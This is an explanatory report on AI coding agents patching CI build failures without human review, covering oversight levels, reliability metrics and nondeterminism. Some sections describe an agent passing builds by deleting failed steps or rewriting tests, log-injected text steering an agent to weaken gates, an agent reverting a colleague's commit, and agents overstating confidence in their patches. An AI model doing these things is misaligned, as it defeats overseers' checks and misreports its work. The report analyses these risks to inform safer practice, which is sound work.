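# Unattended patching by AI coding agents in continuous-integration pipelines: stability, predictability and readiness

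## What happens when a coding agent patches code in a continuous-integration pipeline?

Continuous integration (CI) is the automated building and testing of every proposed code change before it joins a project's shared codebase. For most of CI's history, a server reported that a change had broken something, and a programmer found the cause and fixed it. AI coding agents can now do the repair as well. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read a codebase, run commands and edit files. A CI pipeline can start an agent when a build fails, run the usual checks on the patch it writes (a set of edits meant to fix a fault or make a defined change), and add the patch to the shared codebase. The patching is unattended if no person reads the patch before it joins the shared codebase.

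### One failing build, from trigger to release

Suppose an online shop charges a low delivery rate on orders of ten items or fewer. While tidying the code, a developer types `items < 10` instead of `items <= 10`, so an order of exactly ten items is now charged the higher rate. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) uses the same mistake to illustrate the kind of fault a machine can fix.

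The developer records the edit as a commit, a saved snapshot of the change, and uploads it. The upload triggers the CI server, which makes a fresh copy of the project, installs the libraries it needs and runs the tests. This process is called a build, and the text it prints is the log. One test puts ten items in a basket and checks for the low rate, but the code returns the high one. The test fails, so the build fails. Monperrus and colleagues estimate that about one in four builds fail, most commonly because of failed tests.

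In this shop, the failed build starts an agent. The scaffold (the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and loop) copies the project into a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent's commands cannot reach the live shop. InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a typical arrangement at the publishing company Inkitt, where the agent works in short-lived containers with restricted permissions and a cap on retries.

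Next the agent reads the log, which is long and noisy. A build usually stops at its first failing step, so later faults stay hidden until someone fixes the first. Muna, Rafi and Chen (2026) built a reference repair program for *CI-Repair-Bench*, a collection of real CI failures for testing such programs. It cuts the log into segments, favours the latest ones, keeps earlier ones only if they contain an error message, and has the model build a summary of the failure. It then narrows the search from recently changed files to suspect files to exact lines. When Muna and colleagues replaced the model's step-by-step reading with a keyword search, the best model's repair rate fell from 18.9% to 10.6%.

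The agent now edits the file, changing `<` to `<=`, and reruns the tests in the sandbox. If they still fail, it can read the new output and try again. Once they pass, it opens a pull request, which is a patch submitted for checking and merging (Meta calls it a diff). The pull request triggers CI again, on a clean machine. Each check the patch must pass to move on is called a gate. Typical gates are the tests, a linter that flags suspect or untidy code, a security scan and, in many projects, approval by a human reviewer. After the last gate, the patch merges into the shared codebase, which Meta calls landing.

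A merged patch may not have reached any customers yet. Many teams release in stages, sending the new version to a small share of users first and widening the release if error rates hold steady. If the rates worsen, the team rolls back to the previous version and reverts the patch by merging another change that undoes it. Staged release is a useful safeguard, but it catches only faults that change a metric the team monitors, and only after some users have encountered them. The delivery fault in the example would not cause a crash, so it would keep overcharging customers until someone complained, and a rollback would not refund them.

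### Where a person can stand

A person can read the patch before the pull request exists, between the pull request and the merge, after the merge, or never. That gives four levels of attendance:

1. The agent suggests a fix, and a programmer decides whether to use it.
2. The agent opens a pull request, and a person merges it.
3. The patch merges, and a person reviews it afterwards.
4. The patch merges, and nobody reviews it.

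Levels 3 and 4 are both unattended patching because nobody reads the patch before it is merged. Review after the merge can reduce how long a bad patch stays in the code but cannot prevent it from being merged. Once the code is merged and appears to work, reviewers also have to find time to check it alongside newer work.

Most products are at level 2. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, examined research prototypes and the public documentation of tools from GitHub, GitLab, Amazon, Google and several smaller vendors. These tools submit their changes as pull requests and leave the merge to people. The paper covers only a selection of examples, and vendors' documentation is not the best evidence of what customers do. One exception is a system at Meta that lands some diffs without a human reviewer.

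Level 2 may also be weaker in practice than on paper, because a reviewer who approves a patch without understanding it adds little beyond a formal sign-off. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The fair comparison for unattended patching is therefore with review as tired people actually do it, which is a lower standard than careful review and much harder to measure.

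### What the agent may touch

The shop's fault was in one line of source code, but many CI failures have other causes. Muna and colleagues collected 567 failures from 103 popular Python projects on GitHub and sorted them into 12 types. One build can fail in several ways, so they assigned 893 labels. The table shows the more common types and the four that concern a project's setup, with results for GPT-5-mini, the best of the four models they tested.

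| Type of failure | Occurrences | Repaired by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Linting (code-quality rules) | 208 | 37 (17.8%) |
| Dependencies (conflicting library versions) | 148 | 10 (6.8%) |
| Formatting | 121 | 43 (35.5%) |
| Failed tests | 115 | 15 (13.0%) |
| Package installation | 48 | 0 |
| Project configuration | 34 | 1 (2.9%) |
| Build environment | 32 | 1 (3.1%) |

Dependencies, installation, configuration and environment account for 262 of the 893 labels, or 29%. Their share in practice is probably higher, because the collection includes only cases where the developers changed at least one Python file and excludes builds that relied on secrets, private machines or unstable outside services.

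The repair rates need more caution than the counts. GPT-5-mini repaired 18.9% of the failures overall, but it is a small model, old by late 2026, and the reference program allowed it only one patch, with no retry after seeing the CI result. A current agent should do far better. The ranking of failure types by repair rate is more likely to last, because the logs give more information about some failures than others, whichever model is used. A formatter's error message identifies the rule and the line, whereas the log of a version conflict shows two incompatible requirements without indicating which one to change.

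Fixing this second kind of failure sometimes means editing the files that run the pipeline, which raises the question of whether the agent should be allowed to change them. A workflow file lists the steps that CI performs. An agent with permission to edit it can correct a wrong Python version, but it can also make a failing build pass by deleting the step that failed.

Barnes and colleagues distinguish between data-plane and control-plane authority. Data-plane authority covers actions within one pipeline run, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority covers changes to the pipeline's configuration, approval gates, and rules for release and rollback. None of the systems they examined let an agent change the control plane without human approval.

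Barnes and colleagues regard the control plane as the riskier of the two, mainly because changes to it reach further. A bad patch is one fault, and the gates still check the next patch, but a loosened gate affects every release that follows. The danger grows if an attacker can plant text in a log or an error message. The attacker may then be able to steer the agent that reads it into weakening a gate, which would make it easier to get later harmful changes through. Barnes and colleagues also describe how an agent can gain control of releases gradually. A team lets it write patches, then adjust workflow files, and then adjust the thresholds for release. Each extension looks reasonable on its own, but after enough of them the agent is in effect governing releases, though nobody decided that it should.

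A further reason, which seems the strongest, is that none of the systems in the paper came with formal guarantees about the agent's own behaviour. Any safety they had came from the controls around the agent: permissions, pull requests and approval rules. If those controls are what make the agent acceptable, there is no safety case for an agent that can change them.

Tests fall on both sides of this boundary. They are source code, and an edit to a test looks like any other patch, but they are also gates. In the shop, an agent could make the build pass by rewriting the test to expect the higher delivery rate. For the distinction to be useful, a team should probably treat changes to existing tests as control-plane changes.

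### From dependency bots to language models

Programs were opening pull requests long before language models could write code. Dependabot and Renovate follow a fixed rule. When a library publishes a new version, they propose a patch that updates the version number. In a thirty-day count from spring 2026, Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* attributes 403,000 pull requests to Dependabot and 120,000 to Renovate, compared with 88,943 to GitHub's Copilot, though the count misses agent-written patches that people submit under their own names. Repairnator, which Monperrus and colleagues ran in 2017 and 2018, tried to fix bugs. It monitored the builds of open-source Java projects, reproduced failures and ran three repair algorithms on them, none of which used a language model. On 12 January 2018, a build of a project called geowebcache started at 12:28 p.m. and failed two minutes later.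 Repairnator detected the failure at 1:08 and had a patch at 1:18. A member of the research team checked the patch at 1:35, and the project's developer merged it with thanks at 2:10. The developer believed that it came from a junior engineer named Luc Esape, whom the researchers had invented because they expected people to judge a bot more harshly. Repairnator rarely succeeded. An earlier paper, *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli and Seinturier, 2018), reports patches for 15 bugs from 11,523 test failures. In the first half of 2018, the bot produced 102 patches from 6,173 failures; the team thought 12 were worth proposing, and developers merged five.

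Facebook put the idea into use in 2018 with SapFix, a tool that responded to crashes in its Android app. *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* describes how the tool could undo the change that caused a crash, apply a template drawn from engineers' past fixes or, failing that, make small mutations to the faulty statement. SapFix tested each candidate patch for compilation errors, the original crash and new crashes, then sent it to an engineer and landed it only if the engineer approved. Facebook's *Getafix*, the tool that learned the fixes, also suggested them directly to engineers, which is level 1 in the list above. Language models then widened the range of faults that tools could attempt to fix. Barnes and colleagues trace this development through ChatRepair, which feeds test results back to a model in conversation, and RepairAgent, which plans its own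 steps and chooses its own tools, to the commercial products of 2026. The technology changed almost completely over those eight years, but a person still usually approved the merge.

### Why review became the bottleneck

That person now has far more to read. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, about 110 million, began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) notes that GitHub's figures count only the agents it could detect, so the true share is higher. An independent tracker, Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, found agent markings on 32.5% of a sample of public pull requests through late September. Neither source measures how many patches were merged without anyone reading them.

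In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Osmani (2026) explains that in the past, review happened to keep pace with coding because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than people can read it.

The best evidence on the consequences comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses differences in when firms adopted AI tools to compare their work before and after. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the figures from the study's November update, which covers 655 firms. After a firm adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7%, but resolved issues (finished pieces of work) rose by only 13.7%, a result Chen and Stratton call borderline. The time from submission to approval grew by 56.1%. Hiring more reviewers would not easily fix this, because 82.8% of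 reviews came from people who already knew the code.

Many firms have tried to relieve human reviewers by having another AI review the code. In the LeadDev survey, whose sponsor sells AI code review, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code those same agents wrote. It is unclear whether this reduces the burden on reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at one large software company, in which those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may have adopted the tools first.

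Woodruff argues that the review queue is working as a safeguard because reviewers are catching poor patches and sending them back. Chen and Stratton's findings fit that view. After firms adopted agents, a larger share of changes needed revision, and bug reports per developer did not rise significantly. But they had no data on production incidents, the faults in live systems that affect users or operations, so they cannot show how much harm the extra review prevented. They also simulated how review speed affects software output, which grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. The exact figures from a five-year simulation are unreliable, but a gap that wide gives firms a strong motive to merge some patches without review.

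## What does it mean for a coding agent to be reliable?

A firm deciding whether to let an agent merge its own patches will usually look first at the resolve rate, the share of runs whose patch passes the tests that define the task as solved. Suppose two agents each resolve 60% of the online shop's failing builds. The steady agent fixes every formatting and simple logic fault but no version conflicts. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of fixing any fault, so it might fix a build on Monday and fail on an identical one on Tuesday. The shop could leave formatting faults to the steady agent and send version conflicts to a programmer. It cannot divide the work this way with the erratic agent, which has the same resolve rate but is equally likely to fail on any fault.

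The average also gives every failure the same weight, even though a patch that fails the tests and goes no further wastes a few minutes of computing, while one that deletes customer records could put the shop out of business.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) describe four dimensions of reliability that an average success rate leaves out. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still works when conditions change, predictability is whether anyone can tell when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much harm its failures do. The researchers found the same four concerns in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control.

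Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition cannot yet be applied to AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks an agent will meet or which conditions a guarantee should cover. The last two are easier to settle for patching than for most agent work, because a team's CI history lists the failures an agent would have faced and the sandbox is the same each time. Defining failure is still hard, since a patch can pass every test and be wrong.

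### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, running code and reading files. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

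Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the agents ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always choose its most likely next word. Any remaining variation should come from technical causes such as rounding errors and server load. Reasoning models do not offer this setting and ran on their defaults, which makes their consistency scores harder to compare with the others.

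In further runs, the team used five paraphrases of each task's instructions, written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The team also altered the format of the tools and their data, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

### Consistency

The main measure is outcome consistency. For each task *t*, let *pₜ* be the share of runs that succeed, and let *T* be the number of tasks. Then:

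Outcome consistency = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*pₜ* − 1)²

The sum runs over all the tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four have the same result and 0.04 if three do.

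The steady agent in the shop scores 1. The erratic one would score 0.04 over a very large number of runs, but it would average about 0.23 with five runs per task. Five runs make an unstable agent look better than it is because they often agree by luck. Some published scores have a different problem. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the preprint's formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. The range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the preprint, is therefore out of date.

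With the corrected formula, the 15 agents' average scores across the two benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87. These scores are a poor measure of competence. GPT-5.5 succeeds on 71.1% of tasks and scores 0.71, while the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% and scores 0.80.

That helps explain one of the study's odder findings, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Smaller models fail many tasks every time, and the formula counts this as consistency, so the finding is a poor reason to choose a small model for patching. Larger models may also vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest.

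The study also measured whether agents take similar actions and use similar resources on each run. Agents chose similar kinds of action each time, but in different orders. For patching, the order matters mainly to anyone who later has to work out what the agent did. Resource use varied widely, especially on GAIA, and this could matter more in a pipeline. If CI stops any job that exceeds a fixed time or cost, an agent that sometimes needs far more of either than usual will sometimes fail just by exceeding the limit.

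Rabanser and colleagues name CI pipelines as a place where consistency is essential, because users expect identical inputs to give identical outputs. But a pipeline seldom meets exactly the same failure twice, so the stronger reason is that consistency affects how well a trial predicts later performance. A team has some grounds for expecting an agent to fix the next formatting fault if it fixed every earlier one on all five attempts, but if it fixed each on only three of five, one success is weak evidence that it will fix the next. Research on coding agents often uses a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed.

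### Robustness

Robustness compares an agent's success rate under changed conditions, *A′*, with its success rate under normal ones, *A₀*:

Robustness = min(*A′* / *A₀*, 1)

An agent that resolves 60% of builds normally and 54% under changed conditions scores 0.9. The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better under the changed conditions. Because the formula compares averages, an agent also scores 1 if it fails ten builds it normally resolves and resolves ten it normally fails, which matters to a team that relies on it for the first ten.

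The study calculates the ratio for three kinds of change. In the shop's pipeline, a fault might be a package server timing out while the agent installs a library. An environment change might be an upgrade that alters the layout of the CI log. A prompt change might be one developer writing "fix the delivery rate for ten items" where another writes "orders of exactly ten are overcharged".

Most agents scored close to 1 for handling faults and changes of environment, but the fault scores come from a mild test of how agents cope with broken tools. In the paper's pseudocode, the program that injects faults into 20% of calls also retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. An error therefore reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

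*SSCBench* (2026) describes a more general limit of fault tests. Two runs can contain the same fault and end the same way even though the agent had different information in each. Suppose a broken test runner reports that a bad patch passed. In one run, the agent later opens a log that shows the failure and submits the patch anyway. In another, nothing it reads contradicts the false report. Both runs count as failures, but a better agent could have avoided only the first.

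The models differed more clearly when prompts were paraphrased, with prompt robustness scores on the dashboard ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. The largest losses were on GAIA, while most leading models handled reworded requests well on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks, since an airline request allows only a few sensible sequences of actions, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can lead to a completely different web search.

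Coding may be closer to the airline desk in this respect. SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks that pair real GitHub issues with tests for the fix. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) rewrote 381 tasks from two of its versions in the casual style that developers use with coding agents. When they kept all the information and changed only the style, none of their eight comparisons showed a significant effect. The quality of the paraphrases may also explain the difference from GAIA. Kim and colleagues had a model audit every rewritten task and checked the model's judgements against human ones. Rabanser and colleagues describe filtering out only stray formatting and very short texts, so some of their paraphrases may have lost information.

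Missing information lowered success rates much more. Kim and colleagues found that 88% of real requests state the problem and little else. When they cut the tasks down to match, all seven models resolved fewer of them, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points overall and 9.1 points for bug fixes. The most useful detail in a bug report was the desired behaviour, and leaving it out lowered the success rate by 8.0 points. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug or the details of the environment made no consistent difference. The study did not include the strongest models of its time, which might infer more from the code.

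When a failing build starts an agent, no user describes the problem, so the agent has to work out what to fix from the log. A failed test usually shows the desired behaviour, because it prints the expected value next to the actual one, but a crash or timeout often does not. An agent that does well on failed tests may therefore do worse on crashes, even when the faults are equally simple.

The code around a fault can also affect the result. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote codebases without changing what the code did, for example by renaming variables, swapping the branches of a condition or adding code that never runs. They tested four models, each in two scaffolds, on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each agent attempted every task 20 times on the original code and once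 on each of 20 rewritten versions, for 17,280 runs in all.

Resolve rates fell by up to 6.7 points, significantly so in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The effect was modest given that the rewrites were partly designed to confuse, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest fall. But no model was robust in every combination. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in the mini-SWE agent scaffold and 5.2 in OpenCode, so a team cannot assume that a model that is robust in one scaffold will be robust in another.

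Some individual runs are more worrying than the averages. In one, Kimi K2.5 wrongly attributed a failing test to a rewritten string and submitted an incorrect patch. In another, MiniMax M2.5 found the rewriting in the project's latest commit and reverted it before making its own changes. In a real codebase, that revert would have undone a colleague's work.

### Predictability

A reviewer can reject doubtful patches. Without one, a pipeline needs another way to identify them, and the study tested the simplest candidate, the agent's own confidence. For *N* attempts, let *cᵢ* be the agent's confidence in attempt *i*, from 0 to 1, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

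Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues sort the attempts into bins by confidence. Bin *b* holds *n_b* attempts, with mean confidence *c̄_b* and success rate *ȳ_b*:

Calibration = 1 − Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |*ȳ_b* − *c̄_b*|

The sum is the average gap between confidence and success, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin. If an agent assigns 90% confidence to a group of patches and 55% of them are correct, the gap for that bin is 0.35. If a team merged every patch rated above 85%, nearly half of the merged patches would be incorrect.

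Discrimination is whether the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence. Princeton University's *Methodology* counts a tie as half. A score of 1 means that every success ranks above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

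An agent can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. Suppose it gives every patch 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, and its confidence is useless for deciding which patches to merge. An agent that overstates its confidence but ranks its patches well is more useful, because a team can merge the top-ranked patches and send the rest to a person.

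The Brier score combines the two by measuring the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

The study uses this version, in which higher is better, as its overall score for predictability. That choice is questionable for anyone removing a reviewer, because the score rises with the success rate even if discrimination does not improve. The agent that always states 70% scores 0.79, while one that always states 90%, and is right 90% of the time, scores 0.91.

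The most accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds on 80.0% of tasks and has a Brier score of 0.81. It would have had a better score, 0.84, if it had stated 80% confidence every time. Only three of the 15 agents scored better than they would have by always stating their own average success rate. That average is not available to an agent in advance, but a team can measure it in a trial, and for most of these agents it would have been a better guide than the agent's stated confidence.

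Calibration improved clearly over the two years, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The τ-bench improvement started from a low base, and most models' confidence there was still no better than chance at identifying the tasks they had got right. The 26 tasks are also too few to measure small differences.

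Self-rating is only one possible signal of confidence. The team chose it because ordinary customers of commercial models cannot see the models' internal probabilities. Whether confidence can filter patches in practice is a separate question, because a coding agent can also run tests before it rates its work.

Faulty benchmarks can distort these scores too. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the 24 flawed airline tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, because some correct answers in the full set had been marked wrong. Likewise, if some tests in a team's own suite fail at random or check for the wrong result, a well-calibrated agent scored against them will appear overconfident.

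### Safety

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm results:

Safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

P(violation) is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks at least one rule. E[severity | violation] is the average severity across those tasks, counting only the worst violation in each. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. For a patching agent, the rules might forbid weakening a test, editing the workflow files or printing a password in the log.

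Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall reliability average because the worst harms are rare, and averages hide rare events. If an agent destroys data on one task in a hundred, its safety score is 0.99. Since no agent on the dashboard has an overall reliability above 0.87, including that score would make the dangerous agent look more reliable. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good scores elsewhere cannot offset any decline in it.

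The formula has a milder version of the same weakness. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on four tasks in a hundred also scores 0.99, though most teams would much prefer it to the one that destroys data. A team should assess the frequency and severity of violations separately, and decide in advance which ones would disqualify an agent even if they are rare.

Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations involved money, such as refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o made these judgements, and the team lists checking them against human judgements as future work. The weights are also debatable. The judge's instructions class exposing personal data as a high-severity error, scored 6 to 8 out of 10, but the formula counts that range as medium severity.

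A patching pipeline depends less on such a judge, because ordinary software can check several of the rules. A short script can detect whether a patch changes a workflow file or deletes a test, but it is harder to judge whether an edit has weakened a test.

### How much has reliability improved?

The study's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose only slightly while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that do not, but here too reliability improved less than accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. An agent's reliability also depends heavily on the task. For example, Princeton University's *Agent*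 page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

Reliability seems to improve slowly partly because of how the overall score is calculated. The weakest agent on the dashboard succeeds on one task in six but still scores 0.69 for overall reliability, because it fails consistently and has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. The best agent scores 0.87. Accuracy had far more room to rise, so comparing the rates of improvement in accuracy and reliability exaggerates the gap between them. The lack of progress in telling successes from failures on GAIA does not depend on how the overall score is averaged, and it matters more for patching.

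The newest models on the dashboard date from April and May 2026, so the scores do not cover the agents that firms were using by the end of the year. Neither benchmark involves patching a codebase. The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and Mahmud and colleagues' results show how much scores can change with a second one. Running the models at temperature zero may have made the results look better, since agents often run at higher settings in practice. Jarmak (2026) argues more broadly in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that people evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems, whose reliability also depends on permissions, memory and the software around the model.

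For these reasons the Princeton metrics are more useful to a patching team than the Princeton scores. A team can compute the metrics for its own agent by running it several times on each of a set of past failures from its CI history. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adapts the metrics for one industry in a way that would suit patching. It reports each metric separately, so that a strong result on one cannot make up for a weak result on another. It also has the firm set minimum scores before the runs begin, so that nobody can lower the standard after seeing the results.

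*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on their surroundings. Recoverability is especially relevant to a merged patch. Reverting the code is usually easy, but undoing its effects may not be, as with the shop's overcharged customers.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy because current agents are far from perfectly accurate. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the shop's steady and erratic agents do. Separate measurement might become unnecessary if models keep improving, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but they expect researchers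 to keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve, which would keep measured accuracy well short of perfect.

Under the outcome consistency formula, an agent that succeeds on 80% of runs can score anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so a team learns a good deal by measuring consistency. At 99%, the score cannot fall below 0.96, so the team learns little. The objection therefore becomes sound for consistency well before accuracy is perfect, at least on the kinds of fault where an agent almost never fails.

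A high success rate is much weaker evidence of robustness and safety. Fixing 99% of last year's build failures does not show what an agent will do after the team changes its build tools, or whether its failures leave untidy code or delete records. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They do not explain how they arrived at that range. At 99.9%, a firm that merged 1,000 agent patches a month would still merge about one bad patch a month if its other checks caught nothing, which a shop could probably tolerate but a hospital might not.

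The same three authors expect gains in reliability to slow, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They acknowledge that they could be wrong about the pace. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would reach 100% in about three years. Two years of data cannot settle whether progress will slow.

### Why the standard rises with autonomy

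An agent must be more reliable when its output takes effect without human approval, because errors that would only be a nuisance to a reviewer then become real failures. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures could still be a helpful assistant, but they would not accept it working alone. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, members of the team recommend minimum scores before an agent leaves the sandbox and regular retesting, since an updated model can be less reliable than the one it replaces. They consider a way to undo the agent's actions especially important where no person checks them first.

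The principle is sound, but patching does not divide as neatly into assisted and autonomous work as this suggests, because tests, linters and security scans remain in place when the reviewer is removed. If those checks stop nearly all of an agent's bad patches, a 10% failure rate mostly wastes computing time, but even a 2% rate may be too high if most bad patches get through. A team therefore needs to know how often the agent produces a bad patch that passes the remaining checks, and neither the resolve rate nor any of the Princeton metrics measures that directly.

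The importance of each dimension also changes when no one reviews the patches. If a person reviews every pull request before merging it, poor discrimination mainly wastes the reviewer's time, because they have to read good and bad patches equally closely. Without a reviewer, the pipeline needs an automatic signal to flag doubtful patches, and an agent's confidence cannot provide one if it separates good patches from bad no better than chance.

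## How much do an agent's patches change from run to run, and why?

If the shop started the same agent ten times on the same failing build, it would get ten different records of work and probably several different patches. Nearly all the runs would fix a fault as simple as `<` in place of `<=`, but perhaps only some would repair a build broken by a version conflict. The causes of this variation range from deliberate randomness in the model to a package server that responds slowly.

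### Where the differences come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A higher temperature setting gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. Most agents run at a temperature above zero, so their runs differ by design.

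This randomness can change results even when an agent has no tools. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, tested 16 models five times on each of 100 programming puzzles, using an automatic judge that always gives the same program the same verdict. With one of the two prompts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on 53.8% of its attempts but solved only 36% of the puzzles all five times.

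On ordinary servers, a model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw between tokens. This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which a computer works out (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but works out 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A model does a vast number of such sums for every token. If the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks.

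Rounding would not make runs differ if the server always added numbers in the same order. A server groups requests from many customers into batches, and He and colleagues, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), attribute the differences to changes in the server's load, which change the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by the team behind a widely used program for serving models, explains that the batch size affects how the server splits a long sum into blocks, and so the order in which it adds. The shop's agent may therefore pick a different word because more customers were using the same server at that moment. Many engineers instead blamed the graphics processor, whose parallel units finish their work in an unpredictable order, but He and colleagues reject this explanation because a model's calculations rarely depend on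 which unit finishes first.

Even if the model behaves identically, an agent's tools can return different results from run to run. A package server may time out once, or a flaky test (one that passes and fails at random on the same code) may fail on a correct patch. The scaffold can also cause differences. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, describe a timing error in their own company's agent that crashed a run when the agent called several tools at once, and left little trace in the final answer. With a hosted model, the host can also change the model's build or the routing of requests at any time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, could not control either of these, although they held the agent version, model name, prompt and machine type constant for hundreds of runs.

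### How one word becomes a different patch

Each token a model generates depends on the tokens before it, so one early difference can affect everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces an example from Django, a web framework. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Paginator object. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B, both at temperature zero, produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run assumed the correct file location without searching, but it inserted the new code in the wrong place and caused a syntax error. The second run searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

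Early splits like this are normal. With DeepSWE-preview, another model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the median pair of runs split at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. They expect longer tasks to vary more because the runs have more time to diverge after a split. That is plausible, but an early split is a poor predictor of the result, because different routes often lead to equally good patches. First splits in their data came within the first 1% of a run, yet their strongest agent succeeded in every run on about half of its tasks.

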